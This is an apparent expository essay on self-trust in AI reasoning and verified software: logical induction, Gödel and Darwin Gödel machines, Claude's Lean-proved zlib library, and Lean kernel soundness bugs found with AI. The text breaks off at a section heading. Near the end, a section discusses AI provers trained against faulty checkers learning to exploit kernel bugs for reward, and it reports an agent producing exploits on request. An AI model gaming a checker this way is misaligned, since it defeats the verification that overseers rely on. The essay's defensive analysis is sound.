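Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász (2013) tried to avoid the paradoxes of self-reference by replacing truth with probability. They showed that one can consistently assign a probability Pr(φ) to every sentence φ of a language that can express statements about Pr. Under this assignment, if a < Pr(φ) < b, then the sentence "a < Pr(φ) < b" has probability 1.

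To see how this avoids a contradiction, take a sentence L that means "Pr(L) is less than ½". If Pr(L) were less than ½, the statement saying so would have probability 1. That statement is L, so Pr(L) would be 1, which is a contradiction. If Pr(L) were greater than ½, the statement that it is greater than ½ would have probability 1, so Pr(L) would be 0, also a contradiction. Pr(L) must therefore be exactly ½. The assignment gives probability 1 to the statement that Pr(L) lies within any given interval around ½, however narrow, but it does not determine which side of ½ the value is on.

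This scheme can represent its own probabilities only approximately, though the error can be as small as one likes. More seriously, no computer can carry out the scheme.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives a computable algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them each day as a slower process produces proofs. The probabilities work like market prices for shares that pay $1 if the statement is true. The algorithm sets the prices so that no trader who uses a polynomial-time strategy and risks a limited amount of money can make unlimited profits.

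Their self-trust theorem compares today's beliefs with those on a later day f(n). Let φₙ be a list of sentences that a program can generate efficiently, one for each day n, and let pₙ be a threshold. The weight Wₙ is 0 if the later probability of φₙ is at most pₙ, and 1 if it exceeds pₙ by more than a small margin. In between, it rises gradually. Writing 1(φₙ) for the number that is 1 if φₙ is true and 0 otherwise, and Eₙ for the expected value according to the beliefs on day n, the theorem is

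Eₙ(1(φₙ) · Wₙ) ≳ pₙ · Eₙ(Wₙ).

The symbol ≳ means that the left side may be smaller, but only by an amount that shrinks to zero as n grows. Roughly, if the algorithm learned that it would later consider φₙ more than 95% likely, it would already consider φₙ at least about 95% likely. The inequality is not very informative if Eₙ(Wₙ) is close to zero, because the permitted error may then be larger than both sides.

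The gradual weight handles sentences such as "my probability for this sentence on day f(n) will be below ½". If that probability is exactly ½, the sentence is false and trusting the later belief would be a mistake, so the weight is zero. When such a sentence refers to the same day's probability, the algorithm's probabilities for it approach ½ over time.

The algorithm also comes to assign high probability to limited statements of PA's consistency. For any computable function f, on day n it assigns a probability to the statement that PA has no proof of a contradiction in f(n) or fewer symbols, and this probability approaches 1 as n grows. But its probability for the general statement that PA is consistent does not approach 1.

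Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It uses computing time inefficiently, does not choose actions, and has only poor bounds on how long its beliefs take to become reasonable. An engineer deciding today whether to approve a particular successor cannot tell from the theorem whether the algorithm's current error is small.

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, study agents that maximise expected utility instead of looking for proofs. They credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's obstacle does not apply to such agents. In their simplest result, the agent chooses its response to every observation in a single decision. If the agent affects the outcome only through its behaviour, it gains nothing by modifying itself, because it could already have chosen the modified behaviour. Demski and colleagues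 find this unsatisfying because no version of the agent has to trust a later decision.

Demski and colleagues also prove a theorem for agents that make each choice separately, under much stronger assumptions. A self-modification may change only one response, and the agent must know how good its later choice will be without knowing what it will choose. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. They describe the proofs as sketches and suggest logical induction as a starting point for better ones. One remaining problem is that a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, so a later version should not be bound by them. Even a perfect result would not establish safety, because an agent with harmful goals may also choose not to modify itself.

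### Checking actions instead of trusting a theory

Löb's theorem does not prevent A from approving B if A can prove B safe without relying on B's proofs. Suppose the last step of B's program allows only two commands, "keep the valve shut" and "sound the alarm", whatever B computes. A can read this from the code and prove that both commands are safe. A's proof does not depend on whether T is consistent or on what B believes about the valve.

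Yudkowsky and Herreshoff argued that a theory of trust should cover successors whose actions their predecessors cannot predict. A list of permitted commands partly meets this demand, because A does not need to know which of them B will choose. But many useful commands are safe only in some situations. If the valve has to open occasionally, somebody must decide when it is safe to open, and A may have built B because B is better at deciding this.

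B could then supply a proof with each command. A can check a proof of P and conclude P without the general principle that everything T proves is true. A needs that principle only to approve proofs it has not yet seen. A may even be able to check proofs that it could never have found.

To let A retire, designers could put a small proof checker between the agent and the valve, and let agents replace themselves but not the checker. The designers can prove that every version is safe if they assume that T is consistent and that the safety of each command is a "never" statement. Each command that reaches the valve has been proved safe in T, and a consistent T with enough arithmetic proves no false "never" statements. This arrangement does not require the agents to prove this, which they cannot do in T.

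The drawbacks are that no version can replace the checker or adopt a stronger theory, and that every version inherits any mistake in the definition of "safe". Designers who want a certificate can probably accept these. Löb's obstacle remains for anyone who wants an AI to improve every part of its own reasoning, including its standard for accepting proofs.

### Rewriting after a proof or after a test

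Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a machine of this more ambitious kind, the Gödel machine, in 2003. According to *2006* (2007), an overview of the history and future of AI, the machine's initial software includes a formal goal and axioms about its hardware, its own program and its environment. A search program goes through pairs of rewrites and proofs until it finds a proof that a rewrite will serve the goal better. The machine then carries out the rewrite, even if this destroys the search program.

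*Driven by Compression Progress* (2008) calls these rewrites globally optimal because the machine must first prove that it would gain nothing by searching further for alternatives. *Goedel Machines* adds that this optimality is subject to Gödel's limits on provability. A better rewrite may exist whose benefit can't be proved from the axioms, so the machine will never find a proof that justifies making it. Löb's obstacle can also arise if the new program keeps a proof searcher, since the program's value may then depend on whether its later proofs are correct. The machine can more easily approve a change such as a faster sorting routine that gives the same results.

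In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Zhang, Hu and colleagues replaced the proofs with tests, because they consider it impossible in practice to prove that most changes to an AI system are beneficial. A new testing tool, for example, might help a coding agent in one setup and confuse it in another, depending on how the agent's language model was trained. The difficulty here is the lack of axioms from which such a claim about a language model would follow, rather than Löb's theorem.

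The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one simple agent, a language model with two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. That agent studies the records of its own tests, proposes a new feature and edits its own code, but the language model never changes. The system then tests the new agent on programming tasks and archives it if it can still edit code.

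Over 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the score on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real Python software, rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The new features included more precise editing and choosing the best of several attempts at a task. The improvements also helped a different model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With that model, the original agent solved 19.0% of 200 SWE-bench tasks and the improved one solved 59.5%. Chance alone cannot plausibly explain a difference this large, since the standard error of a score on 200 tasks is at most about 3.5 percentage points.

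Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored worse than their parents, so a rule that accepted only immediate improvements would have discarded them. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues likewise found that an agent's coding score is a poor guide to its potential for further improvement. Their system, which Schmidhuber helped develop, instead judges an agent by its clade, meaning the agent and its descendants. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports their theorem that, under certain assumptions, knowing the true value of this measure would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine. In practice, the system only approximates that value, as *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) notes.

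The original Darwin machine also uses a fixed procedure, written for programming tasks, to decide what an agent should improve. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, made this procedure part of the code that agents can edit. They tested the result, DGM-Hyperagents, on programming, on predicting which research papers a conference would accept, and on writing reward functions to train a simulated robot:

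| System | Task | First agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| DGM-Hyperagents | Polyglot | 8.4% | 26.7% |
| DGM-Hyperagents | paper acceptance | 0% | 71.0% |
| DGM-Hyperagents | robot rewards (score) | 0.060 | 0.372 |

The scores for DGM-Hyperagents are medians over five runs. The rise from 0% on paper acceptance overstates the progress, because the first agent failed only by giving its answers in the wrong format. A version of the Darwin machine adapted to the task by hand reached 59.0%, and its difference from DGM-Hyperagents was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues write that their experiments do not establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement.

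Löb's theorem does not limit these systems, since none of them has to prove anything about its successors. But a high score on programming tasks is not evidence that an agent is safe. The Darwin machine's developers warn that changes which raise the score could introduce vulnerabilities, and that repeated self-modification could make such problems worse. They ran every agent in an isolated environment with strict time limits, recorded each change, and found no harmful behaviour. In the main experiments with both systems, the agents could not alter the tests or the rule for choosing parents. People had fixed the standard for judging new versions, as they would with a proof checker that agents cannot replace. However, passing these tests guarantees nothing about other tasks.

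## An AI-written compression library delivered with a proof

An AI that writes ordinary software can supply a proof with each program, and a small checker can verify that proof. The AI does not have to vouch for its own future reasoning. In February 2026 an AI system supplied such a proof for a compression library, which shrinks data and later restores it.

Kim Morrison ran the experiment at the Lean Focused Research Organization, the nonprofit that develops Lean, using Anthropic's general-purpose model Claude. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026) describes four steps. First, Claude wrote a readable Lean version of zlib, a widely used C compression library. This version then passed zlib's existing tests. The third step was to state and prove theorems about the code. The fourth, unfinished at the time, was to write a faster version and prove it equivalent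 to the readable one.

De Moura, who created Lean, writes that Claude had "minimal human guidance" and no special training or tools for proving theorems. Liang (2026), in *Why Lean?*, describes a larger role for the human expert, including deciding what to prove and diagnosing the deeper failures. Liang's notes cover the project until 22 April and rely partly on an AI's reading of the code. They record about 660 AI sessions and 653 accepted changes. The decompressor took 4 sessions to write and 25 to prove correct.

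That is still little work by earlier standards. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, reports that the seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system, had 8,700 lines of C in 2009 and took 20 person-years to prove correct. The comparison is rough, because an operating system is harder to verify than a compression library.

### The round-trip theorem

The main theorem is that for every sequence of bytes d shorter than 2³⁰ bytes (1 GiB), and every compression level ℓ,

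decompress(compress(d, ℓ)) = ok(d).

Here "ok" means that the decompressor finishes without reporting an error. In words, compressing data smaller than 1 GiB and then decompressing the result gives back exactly the original.

De Moura attributes the size limit to how Claude built the proof. In Lean, one normally has to show that a function halts before proving things about it. One way to ensure that it halts is to give it a limited supply of "fuel" that it uses up step by step. Liang instead calls the limit a deliberate guard against zip bombs, small files that expand to an enormous size. A later version of the theorem on Lean's website replaces the fixed limit with a maximum output size that the caller chooses, so it covers data of any length.

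Incompleteness could not have blocked the original theorem, because it covers only inputs shorter than 1 GiB, and there are finitely many of those. The number of such inputs has about 2.6 billion digits, so a practical proof still needs general reasoning rather than checking each input. The later version covers infinitely many inputs and is a "never" statement, namely that no data ever comes back changed.

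The theorem doesn't require the library to save any space. A compressor and decompressor that both returned their input unchanged would satisfy it. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that other zlib programs can read the compressed files, because the round trip would still work if both halves implemented the format incorrectly in the same way. The test suite provides some evidence about compatibility with other programs.

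### Programs that arrive with proofs

Turing's result and Rice's theorem rule out an algorithm that gives the right verdict on every program. They don't show that "reasoning about program correctness is not possible", as one commenter claimed Turing had proved in the Hacker News discussion *Lean proved this program correct; then I found a bug* (bumbledraven, 2026). Claude had to prove only one program correct, and it could choose both the program and the proof. If it got stuck on a proof, it could rewrite the code to make the proof easier. Lean's checker then only had to check the finished proof. A user who follows this approach rejects every program that lacks a valid proof, including some correct ones.

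George Necula developed this idea in the 1990s under the name proof-carrying code. In 1996, he and Peter Lee applied it to packet filters, small programs that users install in the core of an operating system to select network traffic. A faulty filter could crash the machine. The operating system publishes a safety policy, such as which parts of memory a filter may read, and the filter's author attaches a proof that the code obeys it. The operating system works out from the code what the proof must establish, checks the proof once, and then runs the filter at full speed. If somebody tampers with the code, it either fails the check or still obeys the policy. Nobody has to trust the author, so the scheme works just as well if the author is an AI.

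Rejecting unproved programs is often a small loss, because the author can look for another program that does the same job. If a computer can check whether an output is right for a given input, then a program that tries every possible output in turn and returns the first that passes is provably right whenever it returns an answer. But this program may be too slow to use, and it may be impossible to prove in a given theory that it always finds an answer.

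For example, a program can compute how many steps the Goodstein sequence that starts from n takes to reach 0 by following the sequence. But if Peano arithmetic (PA) proved that some program always returns the right number, it would also prove Goodstein's theorem, which it cannot do. Unlike with the valve controller, rewriting the program doesn't help, because PA can't prove any program for this task correct. A stronger theory such as ZFC does prove the theorem, and so can prove a program for the task correct.

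### A loop and its invariant

Hoare logic, a system of rules that Tony Hoare published in 1969, helps show exactly where incompleteness enters a proof about a program. It uses statements of the form {P} C {Q}, which mean that if condition P holds before the command C runs, and C finishes, then condition Q holds afterwards. Each kind of command has its own rule. The rule for loops needs an invariant, a condition that holds before the loop starts and that every pass through the loop preserves.

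The following program computes n² for a whole number n ≥ 0 by adding odd numbers:

```
s = 0
i = 0
while i < n:
    s = s + 2*i + 1
    i = i + 1
```

A suitable invariant is "s = i² and i ≤ n". It holds at the start, because 0 = 0² and 0 ≤ n. If it holds before a pass and i < n, the pass changes s to i² + 2i + 1, which is (i + 1)², and then raises i by 1, so the invariant still holds. When the loop stops, i is no longer less than n. Since i ≤ n, i must equal n, so s = n². The program does stop, because n − i falls by 1 on every pass and cannot go below 0.

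The rules reduce a claim about a program to claims about numbers, such as i² + 2i + 1 = (i + 1)². Tools like Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, perform this reduction automatically and pass the results to a solver, though a person or an AI often has to supply the invariants. The Lean library's proofs contain similar steps. Its decompressor tracks its position with a byte number and an offset within that byte. According to Liang, one proof shows that this position matches the right place in a plain list of bits at every step.

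### Cook's relative completeness theorem

Stephen Cook proved in 1978 that Hoare's rules add no incompleteness beyond that of arithmetic. In a simple language with assignments, conditionals and while loops over the whole numbers, every true statement {P} C {Q} has a proof if every true statement of arithmetic is available as an axiom.

The main difficulty is showing that a suitable invariant always exists. For a loop, Cook's proof can use the condition that the current values can arise from some starting values satisfying P after some number of passes. This condition holds at the start, and every further pass preserves it. If {P} C {Q} is true, any such values at which the loop stops must satisfy Q. The language of arithmetic can express the condition, even though it refers to a whole run of the program, because one number can encode a finite list of values, just as Gödel used numbers to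 encode proofs. The only statements left to prove are then true statements about numbers.

Incompleteness matters here because no theory that people can use proves all of those statements. For example, let M again be the machine that searches for a contradiction in ZFC. The statement {true} M {false} means that M never halts, since "false" cannot hold afterwards. A natural invariant is "the search has found no contradiction so far". Proving that the next pass preserves it requires Con(ZFC), the arithmetical statement that no ZFC proof ends in a contradiction. ZFC cannot prove Con(ZFC) if it is consistent, and choosing a different invariant would not help.

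The compression library doesn't need anything that strong. Its format uses Huffman codes, which give common symbols shorter codes. Liang describes one proof that the method of assigning codes never runs out of codes of any length, and another that no code is the beginning of a longer one, so the decompressor can tell where each code ends. Both are elementary facts about sums of powers of 2 and finite strings of bits.

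### Faults in code the theorem did not cover

In April 2026 a blogger tested the library by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to find some that make it fail. The kirancodes.me post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes the experiment. The blogger removed the theorems and documentation so Claude would not know the code had proofs, then asked it to look for faults. Over about 19 hours, 16 fuzzers ran the code nearly 106 million times. They found no memory errors in the library's own code but exposed two other faults.

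One fault was in Lean's runtime, the low-level code that every compiled Lean program uses to manage memory. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24 bytes. If n was 2⁶⁴ − 1, this sum was too large for a 64-bit number and wrapped around to 23, so the program could write far more data than the reserved space could hold. A 156-byte ZIP file that listed a false, enormous size for an item could trigger the fault. The release notes of Lean (2026) record a fix in version 4.29.1, dated 14 April.

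The other fault was in the library's archive parser, which reads the headers of ZIP files and was not covered by any theorem. The parser did not check the size given in the header, so a tiny file could make the program request several exabytes of memory and crash.

Neither fault contradicts the round-trip theorem, which is about mathematical functions rather than the machine code that runs. In Lorica's (2026) interview *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*, de Moura says that trusting a result proved in Lean requires trusting only Lean's kernel. This is true of the theorem, but someone who runs the library also depends on the compiler, the runtime, the operating system and the hardware.

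The fuzzing was also a weak test of whether the theorem is right, because it looked mainly for crashes and memory errors rather than for data that changed after being compressed and decompressed. The lack of memory errors is good evidence that the code is safe, but it is probably due more to Lean's design than to the round-trip proof, since Lean guards against reading outside an array even in programs that have no theorems.

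One commenter in the Hacker News discussion pointed out a more important gap. The theorem covers only files produced by the library's own compressor, but an attacker can send the decompressor any file. A specification for hostile input would have to state, for instance, that the decompressor returns either data or an error message for every file and never exceeds a set memory limit. Proving this would take more work, but Gödel's theorem doesn't rule it out.

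### How often AI succeeds at verified code

One success with a well-understood format doesn't show how reliably AI can produce proofs. Yao (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, tested several models on 423 tasks, each of which supplied a formal specification in Lean and required both code and a proof. The best results came from OpenAI's GPT-5.4. It first had five attempts per task, without extended reasoning or any way to search Lean's mathematical library. Yao then allowed both and raised the number of calls to the model:

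| GPT-5.4's budget per task | All 423 tasks | 62 tasks on arithmetic with very large numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 attempts, no reasoning or search | 24.6% | 9.7% |
| 10 calls | 60.3% | 19.4% |
| 20 calls | 79.7% | 32.3% |
| 30 calls | 89.6% | 67.7% |
| 50 calls | 95.0% | 87.1% |

A task the model solved on its fortieth call had a proof all along, so most of the failures at ten calls were failures to find an existing proof. On the large-number tasks, progress was slow for 20 calls and then sped up sharply. Yao suggests the model may have stuck with its first strategy too long before trying a better one.

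The 21 tasks that GPT-5.4 left unsolved might need more calls. Some might also have faulty specifications that no program can meet, since Yao's set includes many specifications that a language model translated from other languages. Independence is possible in principle but would be surprising, because the tasks involve ordinary algorithms and Lean's logic is stronger than ZFC.

However, no fixed search limit is large enough for every provable statement. If an algorithm could calculate a limit on the length of any statement's shortest proof, a computer could search up to that limit to determine whether the statement is provable. No such algorithm exists, because provability in theories like ZFC is undecidable if they are consistent. Some provable statements therefore require very long searches, though nothing suggests that Yao's tasks do.

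Scores are much lower on *VeriContest* (2026), a benchmark of programming-contest problems. GPT-5.5 wrote correct code 97.51% of the time, but when given both a specification and code, it produced a valid proof only 13.82% of the time. Starting from a problem in plain English, it successfully produced the specification, code and proof 6.76% of the time. The problems and conditions differ from Yao's, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. Contest problems usually limit the size of their inputs, so, as with the original round-trip theorem, incompleteness is a poor explanation for these failures.

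The evidence against incompleteness as the cause is more direct for real software. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) took 500 reported problems from existing Python projects and built a specification, a corrected implementation and a machine-checked proof for each. Every task therefore has a provable solution, given some assumptions about the existing code that the corrections call. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 85.0% of the tasks unaided and 95.1% when given the correct formal specification. When it had to write its own specification, it did no better than without one, and only 56% of its specifications passed an audit.

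The most common fault was a specification that covered only part of the required behaviour. One task concerned a plotting program that cut off parts of a histogram because it calculated the wrong boundaries. The correct specification requires the boundary box to contain every point and each of its sides to touch at least one. Without the condition about the sides, a program that always drew a far larger box would meet the specification, and a proof that it did so would be valid.

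*Verified but Vacuous* (2026) describes a system in which language models write code and Dafny verifies it. For some inputs, Dafny assumed the expected test results instead of proving them. Its approval then established that the code was well formed and would halt, but not that it computed the right answers.

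## A false theorem accepted by a proof checker

The round-trip theorem for the compression library depends on Lean's kernel, the program that checks each step of a proof. That kernel has accepted a proof it should have rejected. On 25 July 2026, the computer scientist Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, written in Lean with the help of AI. The file left no steps unproved, and Lean reported no error.

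The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even, and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6 gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Extensive testing has found no exception. A disproof would have to show that some number never reaches 1, either because its sequence enters a loop that doesn't include 1 or because it grows without limit. Anyone could confirm a loop by following it, but computing finitely many terms can't confirm unlimited growth. A disproof might therefore give readers nothing to check except the proof itself.

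### The fault and the fix

On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's file to a short proof of "False", Lean's name for a contradiction, and reported it. The developers pushed a fix one hour later (de Moura, 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*) and released a corrected version the same day (Lean Language Reference, 2026, *Lean 4.32.2*). Since every statement follows from a contradiction, the same trick could have made Lean accept either the Collatz conjecture or its negation. Kumar's file was therefore not evidence for or against the conjecture.

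The fault was in how the kernel handled inductive types, which Lean uses to define kinds of data such as lists and trees. For some complicated definitions, the kernel builds a simplified copy and checks that. The copy could omit part of the original, so the kernel never checked that part and could accept an invalid expression in it. Lean's front end, which translates what users write into the kernel's format, would have caught the mistake, but a program can bypass it and send definitions straight to the kernel. Some people suggested banning such programs. De Moura replied that an attacker could also write Lean's compiled files directly, so the kernel has to reject bad definitions on its own.

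Kumar's file also passed nanoda, a separate kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in the programming language Rust. Nanoda checked the part that the official kernel skipped, but the version that accepted the file was a week old and had an unrelated fault. Kumar's proof hid an expression in a place that the official kernel never examined, and the old nanoda checked that expression but wrongly approved it. Putting two separate tricks in one file would have failed, because each kernel would have rejected the trick aimed at the other.

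Jeremy Chen had already reported nanoda's fault, and a fix was available a week before Gopinathan's report. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers, suggested that both faults were discovered at about the same time because AI models had just become good enough to find them.

### Provable, accepted and true

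Lean's theory is a set of axioms and rules, and its kernel is a program meant to accept only valid proofs in that theory. De Moura called the July fault an implementation bug rather than a flaw in the theory. That would mean Lean accepted a contradiction that, as far as anyone knows, its theory cannot prove.

The kernel can also reject a valid proof. Since September, for example, it has been unable to compute whole numbers that take up more than 128 megabytes unless the user raises the limit, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026). A valid proof that needs a larger number will fail by default.

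Even when the kernel is correct, a proof it accepts establishes only that a statement is provable in Lean's theory, not that it is true. Bresolin and Mamino discuss this using the twin prime conjecture, which says that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by 2. Neither this conjecture, the Collatz conjecture, nor the negation of the Collatz conjecture is a "never" statement, so a consistent theory could prove any of the three even if that statement were false. They show that Lean and ZFC with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals prove the same statements of arithmetic. Anyone who believes the axioms of that set theory should therefore accept that the twin prime conjecture is true if they see a valid Lean proof of it.

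This reasoning fails for a faulty kernel at the first step, which infers that a statement is provable because the kernel accepted it. One could also treat the faulty program as defining its own formal system, whose theorems are whatever the program accepts. In July that system was inconsistent. The second incompleteness theorem applies only to consistent systems, so it did not rule out the program accepting a "proof" of its own consistency.

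### What Lean cannot prove about itself

If Lean's theory is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency. Bresolin and Mamino's argument shows how close it comes to doing so. Lean sorts its types into levels called universes, and any one proof uses only finitely many of them. One can therefore translate the proof's arithmetical conclusions into ZFC plus the axiom that there are n inaccessible cardinals, for some large enough n. For each n, Lean can also build a model of ZFC with n inaccessible cardinals and so prove that this theory is consistent.

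A contradiction in Lean would lead to a contradiction in one of these theories. Lean can prove each theory consistent individually, but it cannot prove the single statement that all of them are consistent, because that statement implies Lean's own consistency.

A stronger theory can prove that Lean's axioms are consistent. One example is ZFC plus the axiom that some inaccessible cardinal has infinitely many others below it. But anyone who doubts Lean's axioms has at least as much reason to doubt the stronger theory. A proof in Lean of its own consistency would be no more reassuring, because an inconsistent theory proves every statement, including its own consistency.

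Engineers can still prove that a kernel's code follows the rules of the theory. Mario Carneiro's lean4lean project aims to do this for a kernel written in Lean. In August, the consistency proof did not yet cover inductive types. Lean4lean's code had the same fault as the official kernel because Carneiro had copied that part of the design. De Moura thought that finishing the proof would have exposed the fault. In December, *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) mentioned rumours that an AI had completed the missing theory, but nobody had published it.

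Meanwhile, Claude wrote another kernel, con-leche, and proved it consistent under Breitner's close supervision. De Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that, by this theorem, everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. A contradiction has no model, so con-leche never accepts one. The proof assumes that the set theory is consistent. Some such assumption is unavoidable if con-leche accepts everything Lean's theory can prove, because otherwise Lean would have proved its own theory consistent.

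The official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is correct. This is slightly circular, because a fault in the official kernel could in principle have let an invalid proof through. But the proof would have to trigger that fault, and other kernels can check the same proof. Con-leche is also fast enough for serious use. It checks Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, in about 100 seconds, and the Lean community used it in November to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

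### How often kernels fail

Before 2026, such faults were rare in Lean. *Lean4Lean* (2024), a paper on Carneiro's project, reports that nobody found a soundness bug in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous major version, during its release history. It contrasts this with periodic reports of faults in Rocq, whose kernel had many interacting features.

AI models have made kernel faults much easier to find. In early 2026 people using Claude Opus 4.6 found seven proofs of a contradiction in Rocq. In Lean, Kumar's discovery was one of several that summer. The release notes *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) and *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), together with the two already mentioned, give the following totals, counting each fault only in the first release that fixed it:

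| Version | Date in 2026 | Soundness faults | Faults that matter for untrusted proofs | Found by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.32.1 | 22 July | 1 | 0 | Patrick Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol |
| 4.32.2 | 28 July | 1 | 1 | Ramana Kumar, with AI assistance |
| 4.33.0 | 10 August | 3 | 1 | Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, with a cybersecurity model |
| 4.34.0 | 14 September | 3 | 3 | Daniel Selsam, with OpenAI's internal models |

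The fourth column is based on the advice of Lean's developers, who recommend checking a possibly dishonest proof by exporting it and rechecking it in a separate process. Faults that can be exploited only inside the original process matter less, because a malicious program running there already has easier ways to make Lean accept a bad proof.

People found eight soundness faults in eight weeks, a sudden increase that came mostly from searching with better tools. According to the developers, exploiting these faults takes a specially constructed input, so a proof written in the ordinary way is very unlikely to trigger one by accident. For example, a fault in Rocq's kernel would undermine the Rocq proof of the Busy Beaver number BB(5) only if that proof happened to exploit it, and a separately written kernel has now checked most of the same argument in Lean.

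Some false results come from faults outside the kernel. In September 2026, the security company Trail of Bits showed Lean displaying check marks next to a nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem (*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*). The company had found the cause, a bug in a function that extracts part of a text, while using GPT-5.6 to review code.

### More kernels or smaller ones

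Checking a proof with several kernels helps if they have different faults. Lean now comes with four kernels besides the official one, and a single command runs them all. The Lean Kernel Arena, a site that compares checkers, keeps the Collatz trick as a permanent test. Lean's *Test "nested-unused-param"* lists 19 programs, 15 of which reject the bad proof. The two that accept it are an old version of the official kernel and a program that, judging by its name, reads the file without checking it.

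The number of kernels matters less than how independent they are. Lean4lean shared the Collatz fault because it copied the official design, and several programs in the Arena appear from their names to be variants of nanoda. One of the September faults affected both the official kernel and nanoda, although neither is a copy of the other. Someone using a powerful AI to find faults can search every kernel, so even two unrelated faults may turn up together, as they did in July.

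Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, argues for smaller kernels instead. Paulson developed Isabelle, a proof assistant whose kernel contains only basic rules. Separate code uses those rules to construct inductive types and recursive functions. A mistake in that code may cause a construction to fail, but it cannot produce a contradiction, because every step must still go through the kernel. Lean's kernel handles inductive types itself, and the July fault was in that part of the kernel.

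Paulson's approach takes laborious programming. HOL Light and HOL4, the two systems Paulson recommends most highly for soundness, also use a logic that is weaker than ZFC and leaves more statements undecided. If ZFC is consistent, this logic cannot prove the valve controller safe. Most software verification doesn't need the extra strength, so a more reliable kernel is probably worth the loss. A small kernel is also easier to verify, and HOL Light already has a verified version called Candle, which Kumar helped build.

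Paulson is less convincing about independent checkers. On 30 July he wrote that he knew of no case where one had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. Within days, de Moura reported that nanoda, one such checker, had caught all the faults in Selsam's first batch. Those faults came from a deliberate search rather than from a proof somebody wanted to use, but catching them shows that a second kernel can stop a bad proof.

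Adversarial searches like Selsam's are good at finding faults, but they cannot show that none are left. A verified kernel gives a much stronger guarantee about its own code, but it still depends on the compiler and the runtime. One of the September faults lay there and could corrupt the official kernel's memory, leading it to accept a contradiction. A correct proof about the kernel's algorithm would not have prevented this. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and to prove that the translation follows the same algorithm. De Moura considers it very unlikely that the Rust compiler or runtime shares the fault in Lean's, so the two versions together protect strongly against this kind of error.

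### AI systems trained against a checker

Developers can train an AI system to prove theorems by rewarding it whenever a checker accepts its proof. If the checker has a fault, the system gets the same reward for exploiting the fault as for finding a real proof, and on a hard theorem the exploit may be easier to find. On a false statement, only an exploit can earn the reward. Training on many conjectures, a large share of which may be false, could therefore encourage the system to exploit faults.

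Current AI systems can exploit such faults. After Selsam reported one of the September faults, an OpenAI agent produced two different exploits from it. There is less evidence that AI systems do this without being asked. In December 2025, Rute (2025) said in a discussion among Lean users that AI-written proofs that took advantage of quirks in Lean were rare so far. A year later, Breitner had not seen any AI agent try to exploit a fault in Lean unless explicitly asked to.

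This could change quickly, and an exploit would be hard to spot in a very long proof. De Moura mentions one Lean project with more than 50 million lines, which nobody could read in full. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) sensibly argues that acceptance by Lean is an important signal, but that AI-generated code needs some tests first. Even a perfect kernel checks only the formal statement, which may differ from what the author claims to have proved. Developers who train AI systems on proofs can protect themselves by requiring several up-to-date kernels to agree. They can also include some statements they know to be false, since any accepted proof of one would reveal a fault.

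### Programming errors and Gödel's theorem

Programming errors threaten Lean's reliability much more than incompleteness does. In July, such errors let the kernel accept a contradiction, and people found more errors within weeks. The second incompleteness theorem means that confidence in the consistency of Lean's theory has to come from something other than a proof in Lean, such as mathematicians' long experience with set theory, but it doesn't make a consistent theory prove anything false.

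That confidence could be misplaced, and an inconsistency in the theory would be harder to repair than a fault in the kernel. Developers can correct a faulty kernel and users can then recheck their proofs, but if Lean's axioms led to a contradiction, mathematicians would have to replace some of them. Even then, much of the work on verified software would probably survive. The compression library's proofs, for example, need only elementary facts that are provable in much weaker theories.

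## AI proofs whose formal statement differs from the claim

Even with a correct kernel, somebody has to check that the formal statement means what its author claims. On the Xena blog in November 2026, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gave a two-line example in Lean. The code gives the name "FermatsLastTheorem" to the statement that aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ for any natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. Fermat's theorem is about positive numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include 0. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement is false.

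Lean accepts the definition because a false statement can still be well-formed. If the kernel works and the theory is consistent, Lean would reject any attempted proof of that statement. People therefore tend to notice when a formal statement is too strong, because nobody manages to prove it, although someone could prove its negation and wrongly conclude that Fermat's Last Theorem is false. A statement that is too weak is easier to miss because it can have a valid proof.

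### Four questions about AI-written Lean code

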